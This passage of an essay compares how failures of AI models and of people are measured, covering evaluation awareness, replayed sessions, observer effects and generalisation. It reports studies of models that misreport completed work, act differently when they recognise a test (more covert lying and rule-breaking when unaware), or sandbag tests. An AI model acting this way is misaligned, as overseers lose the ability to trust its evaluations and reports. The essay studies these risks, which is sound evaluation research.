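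Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they change files and send messages. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They then gave a language model acting as judge one real and one imitated continuation of each session. At first, the judge picked the imitation as the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only network services. For GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour in imitated and real sessions were also similar. This similarity is more useful evidence than the judge's inability to tell the sessions apart, because two sessions can look equally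 real and still lead to different mistakes.

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's records, so the team also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their chats published. Forecasts for three GPT-5 models based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

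Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, since the average error across all eight categories of misleading behaviour was a factor of only 3.6. WildChat conversations contain almost no agent work, and most have two or fewer messages from the user. An outside tester can use them to roughly estimate common chatbot failures, but not to judge an agent.

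### An agent that failed while its tests passed

Wu kept detailed records of failures in an agent that ran about 40 scheduled jobs on one computer and sent the results to its owner through messaging apps. By June 2026 the agent had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automated checks. Over eight weeks that spring, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something went wrong but the automated checks showed no problem. The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

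One incident began with a malformed character in text that the agent had collected from the web. The character cut short a request to a language model, and the server returned an error message. A mistake in the code made the program store such error messages with its research findings. The program then instructed a language model to find common themes in these messages, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts many AI models). There was no such crisis, but the system sent the analysis to the owner in a routine digest.

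Every test passed because each part worked as designed. Testing the language model alone would also have revealed little wrong, since it had produced a fluent summary of the material it received. The most important part of the repair was a small change to one command to keep error messages separate from the data.

In another incident, the agent finished a task and saved a note about it in HEARTBEAT.md, which happened to be a control file. When the file contained any text, the system instructed the model to reply with a short code whenever nothing needed attention. The messaging software removed that code before delivery, so the owner received no answer to any message for 13 hours.

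Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place beforehand could have caught them. Those checks would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. Twelve incidents fell into categories that nobody had thought to check. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the incidents. A test suite can therefore become good at catching past failures while still missing most new ones.

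This was one system with one operator, and Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents without an independent check. The zero is also largely a result of how Wu chose the cases, because an incident counted only if it had got past the automated checks. Those checks would look better in a study that included the faults they had stopped. The 12 uncovered categories are more informative, because they suggest that more tests of the existing kinds would not have helped. A Good-Turing estimate could not have indicated that these categories existed either, because it requires tests drawn from real use. About 70% of the failures were found because someone reading the agent's output noticed something odd. That share may be lower for systems with less attentive owners.

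### Do people make the same errors in tests as at work?

Tests of people have some of the same weaknesses. An examiner sets hard questions, a simulator crew expects an emergency, and a marker can miss a mistake. These weaknesses can raise or lower the measured failure rate. As the visual search experiments showed, a test in which targets are common can make people seem more reliable than they are at work.

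Spreadsheets built in laboratory experiments had errors more often than those in use at work. Boehm and Basili describe a 1987 experiment in which experienced users built 27 spreadsheets. Of these, 44% contained significant errors, mostly in formulas, though their makers were confident that they were accurate. In later laboratory experiments, between 35% and 90% of spreadsheets had errors, compared with between 21% and 26% of spreadsheets in use at work.

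Boehm and Basili think the rate at work is lower because people had already corrected some errors while using the spreadsheets. That is plausible, and it would mean that the workplace figure, unlike the laboratory one, leaves out mistakes that had already been corrected in use. But the spreadsheets from work may also have been easier to build, or their errors harder to find, since an auditor often doesn't know the right answer, as an experimenter who sets the task does.

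These figures compare how often errors occur, but don't show whether the errors are of the same kind. If people in the laboratory mostly mistyped formulas and people at work mostly used out-of-date prices, the laboratory results would be little help in preventing errors at work, even if the two error rates were identical. To check whether the kinds of error match, researchers would have to sort errors from both settings into the same categories, as OpenAI did for its models. Airlines are well placed to do this for pilots because they can record errors both in simulators and on ordinary flights.

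## How models and people behave when they know they are tested

A pilot in a simulator knows that an instructor is watching, and may fly differently for that reason alone. This problem is separate from choosing the wrong cases. If a test suite has too many hard questions, a tester can add easy ones or reweight the results. But if a person or model behaves differently when a case looks like a test, even a perfect sample of real cases will give misleading results when something reveals that they are being tested.

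Suppose a system fails in 1% of real cases, but never in a case it recognises as a test. A tester runs a million cases in exactly the right proportions:

| Share of tests the system recognises | Expected failures | Failure rate the tester would report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.01% |
| All | 0 | below 1 in 330,000, by the rule of three |

In the last row, the true failure rate is 3,300 times the reported limit. Ten million tests would lower the limit tenfold but leave the true rate at 1%. Running more tests that the system recognises only confirms that it doesn't fail when it recognises a test. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, as when a good driver panics in a driving test.

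### What people can do and what they usually do

Psychologists distinguish *maximum performance*, how well people work when trying their hardest, from *typical performance*, how well they work from day to day. In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli measured both in supermarket cashiers. For typical performance, they used checkout scanner records from ordinary shifts. For maximum performance, they had the cashiers ring up a standard set of goods as quickly and accurately as they could, knowing it was a test.

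Cashiers' speed in the test correlated only weakly with their everyday speed, at below 0.4 for both new and experienced cashiers. Even a correlation of 0.4 would mean the test accounted for only 16% of the variation in everyday speed. A shop that hired the fastest cashiers in the test would often not get the fastest at work.

One explanation is that nearly everyone makes an effort in a short test, so the results mainly reflect ability, while effort varies much more over months of ordinary work. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this on 138 people who had to search the internet for information. Participants worked harder and more persistently under conditions designed to bring out maximum performance. Many human failures are lapses by people who know what to do, and a test that brings out their best effort will miss most of those lapses.

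### Washing hands when someone is watching

Hospitals have measured this effect many times, because staff should clean their hands at set moments and often don't. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports a four-year study in an intensive care unit in São Paulo, where sensors in two rooms detected when staff should have cleaned their hands and whether they did. Human observers recorded compliance of 64.7%, and the sensors recorded 70.6% while they were watching. When no observer was present, the sensors recorded 40.3%.

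By the sensors' count, staff failed to clean their hands 60% of the time when nobody was watching, about twice the 29% rate when they were observed. The observed rate came from 490 opportunities, so its margin of error was about four percentage points. Observing 10,000 more opportunities would have shrunk that margin without bringing the rate any closer to 60%. Some of the gap may have other causes, since the unobserved rate covers all 24 hours and comes from an improved version of the sensors.

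*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites studies at other hospitals that compared open with secret observation. (The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour that comes from knowing they are observed.) The difference was 7 to 16 percentage points before 2009 and 30 to 34 points after a stricter international standard came in that year. Because the difference varies so much, nobody can correct an observed rate by subtracting a standard amount.

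According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, the effect of being watched depends partly on how low compliance was to begin with and how easy it is to comply. Observation probably distorts measurements of carelessness more than measurements of skill, because anyone can clean their hands more often by deciding to, while a fingerprint examiner who can't tell two similar prints apart gains much less from being watched.

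Institutions deal with this partly through unannounced checks. Hospitals send secret observers, and airports add images of weapons to real X-rays. But *Compliance of Health Care Workers with Hand Hygiene Practices* cites a warning that staff eventually detect observers who don't belong to the team. Hospitals can also keep observation periods short, or let staff get used to the observer. Another way is to use a long record of ordinary work, such as the cashiers' scanner data or a driver's insurance history, because few people can keep up their best behaviour for years.

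### How researchers tell whether a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used. In practice, the network detects features that tests have and real requests lack, such as exam-style wording or a suspiciously convenient set of files. Researchers measure it in several ways, none of which captures it fully.

The most direct way to measure whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it came from one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the model's answer doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while doing the task.

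Researchers can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In their study of replayed conversations, Williams and colleagues used both methods on GPT-5.2. They also searched for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how the task is graded or supervised. They compared real conversations, replayed ones and several traditional tests:

| Setting | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
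|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for secretly pursuing other goals | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so the zeros for software and mathematics are unsurprising. The first column shows that GPT-5.2 could identify almost every traditional test, largely from obvious signs such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

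The replayed conversations were about as hard to recognise as real ones, which is good evidence that replaying avoids most of the usual clues. But this was an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model continuing an older one's conversations might notice that the earlier replies are unlike its own. Replays are even harder to disguise when the model is acting as an agent, because inconsistencies in simulated tool results can reveal that the replay is artificial, as OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026). Real tools also produce odd results, however, and in a discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one commenter said that tool errors prompt remarks about testing in both real and simulated use.

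### Recognition that leaves no trace in the text

A model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this in six models with public weights. They used a *probe*, a simple calculation on a network's internal signals, to score how test-like each prompt was. Given one prompt from a test and one from a real conversation, the probe could pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time in every model, at the layer where it worked best. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness.

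The probe's scores also correlated only weakly, at most 0.19, with whether an answer mentioned a test. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because so few answers mentioned a test that even perfect agreement could not have produced a correlation above about 0.4. The probe may also have responded partly to subject matter, which differed between the real conversations and the test questions.

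*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Montoya, Haskins and Adams, gives clearer evidence from models deliberately trained to behave differently in tests. The models had learned to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) more often when a coding task looked like a test. The researchers resampled the main model's reasoning until they could find no mention of testing. The model still used type hints seven percentage points more often in test-like tasks, and a smaller model kept a gap of 65.3 points under the same method. A model may therefore behave differently in tests even when no mention of testing can be found in its reasoning, though the experiment doesn't show how common this is in ordinary models.

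Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) draws on the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s tests of frontier models before release, and reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

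Developers' own reports from late 2026 describe the same difficulty. In September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of that model's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. The November system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports more such signs, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

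Figures from different developers can't be combined into a trend because the tests and graders differ. Comparisons by a single developer are more useful. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

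### Does recognition change what a model does?

Recognising a test matters for reliability only if it changes behaviour. Testers can check this by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar cases from real use, without working out what the model has recognised. But any other difference between the two sets of cases could also explain a difference in behaviour, and the comparison requires a model that is already in use.

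Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a comparison of models' behavior in tests and in real use, which OpenAI published on November 3, 2026. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings they met during a task, and compared the results with similar cases in records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

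Most people fear the opposite, that models behave well only when watched. The difference probably arose from what the models thought was being tested. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and runs with different guesses may have differed in other ways. OpenAI also reports that models that scored better on the test tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped to rank them even though it gave the wrong failure rate.

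Experiments that change a model's belief about being tested are better evidence of cause and effect. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports such an experiment with Qwen3-32B on FORTRESS, a set of safety prompts. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as a test of its limits. The experiment checked whether the belief caused this difference by inserting one belief or the other at the start of the reasoning in runs that had not mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 inserted texts changed compliance in the expected direction.

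Several other experiments found that models behave better when they recognise a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI models. Removing remarks about testing increased covert actions, such as lying or deliberately breaking rules, and adding them reduced these actions, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. The study's main result was that safety training cut the rate of covert actions in the model o3 from 13.0% to 0.4%. But the training also made remarks about being tested more common, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

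The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines how models' own values bias their answers. Telling the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this bias in almost all of them. This statement may have worked partly as a request to be careful, though, which is different from a model recognising a test unaided.

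### The case that it makes little difference

Other studies found weak effects. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models, and this changed the answers only slightly, if at all. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found only a weak link in open-weight models between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it examined the behaviour in depth in just one model.

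If these results hold generally, high rates of recognition are less alarming than they look. Nearly every student knows when they are taking an exam, and their marks still partly reflect what they have learned. Recognising a test will not enable a model to tell a tumour from a shadow if it otherwise can't. As with the nurses and the fingerprint examiners, recognition should matter most for failures that the system could easily avoid, such as misreporting its work, and least for errors caused by a lack of ability. An exception is *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Anthropic's risk report discusses this possibility for tests of dangerous abilities.

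The weak effects have two other possible explanations. Editing what a model writes may leave its underlying recognition of the test in place, as it did in Montoya and colleagues' experiment. Opposite effects can also cancel out. If a model interprets a prompt as a test of ability in half its runs and complies 15 points more often, but interprets it as a test of limits in the other half and complies 15 points less often, its average compliance doesn't change.

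Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is, as the covert-action experiments suggest, or less safe, as in OpenAI's test of warnings. The evidence doesn't support one general correction for it, so a reported failure rate for conduct is hard to interpret unless the tester has compared it with the rate in real use or in replayed cases that the model can't tell from real ones.

### Copies of real situations, and one response shared by every copy

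Testers have a clear advantage with models because they can give a model an exact copy of a real conversation as often as needed, and reset the model so that it doesn't remember earlier runs. A nurse, by contrast, would notice if a hospital repeated last Tuesday's shift, and a nurse who discovers a secret observer will remember it and warn colleagues.

But a model may have learned what tests look like from its training data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that this knowledge can make models behave more safely in tests, even when they never mention being tested. OpenAI also warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. Testers therefore have to check whether each new model recognizes a replay as a test, even if the previous model didn't.

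People also differ in how they respond to being watched. Among 1,000 nurses, some clean their hands whether or not anyone is looking, and others forget even with an observer in the room, so an open inspection will still find some failures. Copies of one model don't differ in this way. If the model tends to behave well whenever a case looks like a test, testing more copies won't reveal that tendency, but a single set of cases that the model can't distinguish from real use could reveal it in every copy.

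## What a passed test implies about untested cases

Driving examiners watch a learner for less than an hour, and those who pass may then drive on roads the examiners never saw them use. The examiners assume that someone who can join a busy motorway can also stop at an empty junction. Even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, a tester still has to ask whether its success on a hard task implies success on an easier one.

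### Why a short examination works for people

People have similar eyes, brains and schooling, so they usually find the same things hard. Nearly everyone who can do long division can also subtract, so a long-division question tests both.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question exposes the mistake. A short exam can rule out all the common misunderstandings if each would cause a wrong answer to at least one question. The same exam is a valid test of a model's understanding only if every way the model might misunderstand is one that people share.

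Researchers asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When asked to produce an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time. They also misclassified more than a quarter of the examples they were given, where guessing would get half wrong. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

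This is good evidence that a correct definition is a poor guide to whether these models can use a concept. It is weaker evidence that the models differ from people, because the researchers did not measure how often people who gave correct definitions failed the same tasks. They relied on examples of mistakes they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. But plenty of people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a friend's story.

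Mancoridis and colleagues point out that if a model gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions, it should get about 95% on other questions from the same source, and that the same is true of a person. The rule of three therefore doesn't depend on models resembling people. The resemblance matters when someone uses the exam score to predict performance on a different task.

### What people expect after seeing one answer

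Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second, more capable model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three kinds of problem. If the three come up equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

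In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use a similar example to explain how a better model can do worse in practice. To find out what people infer from a model's answers, they asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 responses on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimates for the other. They also trained a small language model on the responses to predict when people would change their estimates, and it predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

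They then used these predictions to score eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' results. When overconfidence and underconfidence counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. But GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, for a cautious user who gives a model a task only when at least 99% sure it will succeed. Alpaca, a far smaller model, had the best score for that user, 0.392.

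That reversal is small. At the 99% setting, almost all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the scores mean roughly that people would have given GPT-4 a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, and Alpaca a 61% chance on those it failed. The gap comes from estimated beliefs and 500 sampled pairs of questions. A person who answers most questions correctly would probably also raise expectations about the rest, and the study has no human test-takers for comparison. The results do show that people expected these models to succeed on many questions that they failed.

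A model's explanations may help people predict its behavior, but not reliably. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations helped participants most when the next question depended on a criterion in the model's explanation. When the next question gave participants too little information, explanations helped little, and a plausible but irrelevant detail could mislead them.

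### Hard tasks passed and easy tasks failed

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for a range of tasks so easy that users could rely on a model's answers. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reorganising information. They rated each task's difficulty by how many people would be expected to fail it.

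The models failed more often on tasks that people consider hard, but they made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% of even the easiest tasks right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on tasks of medium or high difficulty, though its answers to the easier science questions were nearly perfect. The study left out models that reason at length or use tools such as calculators, so its results describe an earlier generation of models.

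On standard exams, newer models rarely fail easy questions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models, up to GPT-5, questions from four exams whose difficulty for real students was known. On the US medical licensing exam, 70.4% of the questions in the hardest third were answered correctly by at least 90% of the models. The share of questions in the easiest third that most models got wrong ranged from 0% to 1.3% across the four exams. This measure is lenient, because it does not count an easy question that ten of the 21 models got wrong.

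The order of difficulty still differed between models and students. The correlation between the two orders was 0.13 for the medical exam and 0.39 for school mathematics. The medical figure is low partly because nearly all the models answered the same three-quarters of the questions correctly, which leaves few differences in difficulty to rank.

Failures on items that people find easy are more common outside standard exams. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of word puzzles, models missed some words, including "data" and "papa", more than 92% of the time, although over 80% of people found them. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared children with models that process images and text. Larger and better models came closer to the children's order of difficulty across six kinds of task, but the match within each kind was weak.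 People found it easier to mentally rotate flat shapes than solid ones, while the models did better with solid ones. A tester who gave a model only the solid shapes, which people find harder, would therefore overestimate how well it does with flat ones.

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, provide figures for a recent model. Each of their Dutch puzzles gives three clues to a single word, such as *advocaat*, which is a football coach's surname, a drink and a lawyer. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.8% of 200 puzzles, compared with between 49.5% and 61.0% for people. It solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people who tried them had missed, which implies about 93% of the other 157. So puzzles that were hard for people were also harder for the model, but it still failed about one in 15 of those that at least one person had solved.

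How closely a model's order of difficulty matches people's also depends on the type of model. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested how well people and models understood code that had been deliberately made hard to read. The correlation with people's order of difficulty averaged between 0.24 and 0.30 for reasoning models and was not significant for other models.

A model's own ratings of difficulty are a poor guide to which tasks it will get right. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), researchers added a red herring to problems from a graduate economics exam. The models could identify the hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings had little relation to whether they answered correctly. The red herring reduced accuracy most on problems they had rated easy. This may be partly because the models often failed the hardest problems even without it, so there were fewer correct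 answers to lose.

### Same accuracy, different errors

Two judges who make the same number of errors may make them on different cases. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure the overlap with a score they call *error consistency*:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both judges are right about a case or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated. A κ of 1 means that they always agree, and a κ of 0 means that they agree no more often than expected by chance.

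Suppose two judges are each 95% accurate. If their errors were independent, both would be right in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and both wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.05. Nearly all of the 91% agreement comes from both judges usually being right.

In 1,000 cases, each of these judges makes 50 errors, and they share only five. If one is a person and the other a model, a tester who tried the model only on the 50 cases the person got wrong would find five of the model's 50 failures. If κ were 0.8, the tester would find about 40.

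Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. Some of the test images combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. On these images, the average κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.62 between two networks. Between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, it was only 0.07. More accurate networks did not make more human-like errors on these images or on line drawings, though they did on silhouettes.

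Differences in accuracy limit the maximum κ. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% and networks 54%. A person and a network with those scores must disagree on at least 21% of cases, which caps κ at about 0.56 even if the network fails every case that the person fails. When one is more accurate than the other, a low κ is therefore partly due to their gap in accuracy.

The later studies of language models mostly compare orders of difficulty instead of calculating κ, but they also find that models resemble each other more than they resemble people. In the word-puzzle study, the correlation between models averaged 0.457, higher than any model's correlation with people, though the two figures used different units. Li and colleagues asked models to estimate how hard questions would be for students, and the models' estimates agreed better with each other than with the students' results.

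### Conditions for a fair comparison

A difference between a person's score and a model's may come from the way the tester gave the test. At least five conditions need to match:

| Condition | How a mismatch can mislead |
|---|---|
| Inputs | A doctor who has the patient's notes knows more than a model that has only the scan |
| Time | People in the image experiment saw each picture for a fifth of a second, a limit with no clear equivalent for a network |
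| Instructions | A person can ask what a question means, while a model may fail because of one awkward wording |
| Permission to abstain | Someone who may leave a question blank will make fewer errors than a model that has to answer |
| Scoring | A grader that accepts one exact word will mark a valid alternative wrong, as happened in seven of the Dutch puzzles before van Noord and Voors corrected the answers |

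Allowing test-takers to decline questions can change whether people or models look better. Suppose a person answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and declines the other 30, while a model gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The model has more correct answers, but the person has made no errors. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted correct, incorrect and avoided answers separately. They found that models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers than earlier models, but also more incorrect answers, because they rarely declined.

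The psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes *performance*, what a system does on a test, from *competence*, what it is able to do. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* explains that the way a tester presents a task can hide what a person or machine is capable of. A child who knows the answer but can't work the touchscreen will score badly, and so will a model that gives the right answer in the wrong format.

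A comparison of competence should remove obstacles such as fatigue for both sides, but choosing who should do a job requires knowing how each side performs under the conditions of that job, which may differ from those of such a test. If radiologists work tired at the end of a shift and the software doesn't tire, letting the radiologists rest before the test would make the result less useful to a hospital choosing between them.

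Background knowledge is harder to equalise. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of spotting pedestrians, where an algorithm has only the skills it was trained to develop, but a driver can't set aside what they know about how pedestrians behave. Human bias can also affect how researchers interpret a network's behaviour, and *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) presents a case where this happened.

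### Do critics ask more of models than of people?

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that many comparisons are unfair because critics measure machines against an inflated idea of human ability, a bias Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". Buckner finds it in four common complaints about neural networks: they need too much data, tiny changes to an image can fool them, nobody can see how they reach decisions, and they exploit flaws in how their trainers score them instead of learning the task. Buckner replies that people also learn from more examples than common sense suggests, reach decisions in ways that are hard to inspect, and exploit flaws in how others reward them. Buckner also suggests that a network's answer on an altered image may sometimes be correct.

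Studies of people support the general charge that critics overrate human performance. Most of the fingerprint examiners were unaware of ever having wrongly ruled out a match, and the insurance underwriters differed from one another far more than their executives expected. The charge also applies to Mancoridis and colleagues' experiment, which assumes that people who can define a concept can use it. But Buckner's argument does not resolve the main difficulty with untested cases, because people may be worse than critics suppose and still fail in more predictable places than a model does. Buckner also explicitly sets aside whether networks' strategies transfer to very different tasks.

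Other researchers see a bias in the opposite direction. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers are too quick to conclude from matching outputs that a network works like a human mind. They apply the idea of *severe testing*, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo explains in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*. By this standard, a result is good evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false, had it been false.

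In one experiment, people and networks learned to sort objects into categories that depended on how their parts were arranged, such as which part was on top. Both did well on new objects with the familiar arrangements. When the researchers kept the parts but swapped their positions, people changed their answers and the networks didn't. The networks had learned to sort by which parts were present, which was enough for every earlier object. Tests with the original arrangements would not have revealed this, however many the researchers ran.

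Bowers gives another example in a comment on Mayo's post. A model called Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than existing psychological models in 159 of 160 experiments. But when Bowers and colleagues gave it a memory test, it could often recall 256 digits, while people manage about seven. A journal editor who rejected their criticism replied that Centaur was not a theory and shouldn't be expected to match people in extreme situations. That is a fair defence of a tool for predicting results in familiar experiments, but by making it the editor concedes that success in those experiments doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

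Buckner's argument and Bowers's are compatible, because a network that fails a task people also fail may still work the way people do, and one that passes a task people pass may work differently. Someone interested only in reliability can ignore how the network works if the tests include every kind of case that occurs in use. For example, the network that sorts objects by their parts would be perfectly reliable in a factory where the arrangement of the parts never changes.

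### How many more tests a model needs

Suppose a job involves 50 kinds of case, and an employer wants evidence that the failure rate is below 1% on each kind. By the rule of three, this takes about 300 tests per kind with no failures. If a person's success on the five hardest kinds reliably predicts their success on the other 45, the employer can test the person on those five alone, which takes 1,500 tests. Testing a model takes 15,000 if its success on some kinds doesn't predict its success on others.

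It is practical to give a model ten times as many tests as a person. In the earlier example, a tester could run a million cases on a model, 227 times as many as a professional judges in a year. If the model needed ten times as many tests, that advantage would fall to a factor of about 23. But if the job involved 2,000 kinds of case, and passing the five hardest still implied that a person would pass the rest, the model would need 600,000 tests. That is 400 times as many as the person would need, which would more than cancel the advantage. Someone also has to check the answers to all the extra tests.

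The contrast is smaller than these numbers suggest, because the order of difficulty is somewhat useful for models and not perfectly reliable for people. If the employer wants only an overall failure rate and can draw cases at random from the job itself, the model and the person need the same number of tests. The model is at a disadvantage when the employer wants assurance about every kind of case. The disadvantage is greatest for kinds that nobody thought to list, because the model has not been tested on them, while a person's general competence may help.

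Testers could partly make up for this by designing short exams for models. Different models have difficulty with similar tasks, so results from many models might show which tasks best predict success on other tasks, as long experience with people has done for human exams. But the study of hard-to-read code found that reasoning models and other models have different difficulties, so testers would have to recheck such an exam whenever developers change how they build models.

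## Two direct comparisons: driving and breast screening

Driverless taxis and breast-screening software now do enough real work that researchers can count their failures and compare them with people's, rather than predict them from tests. They measure the taxis' crashes per mile against those of human drivers in the same cities. For screening, a Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their breast X-rays.

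### A human benchmark for driving

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Simple counts of its crashes are misleading. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, but the fleet grew over the same period. The taxi was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes reported in 2026 by early October.

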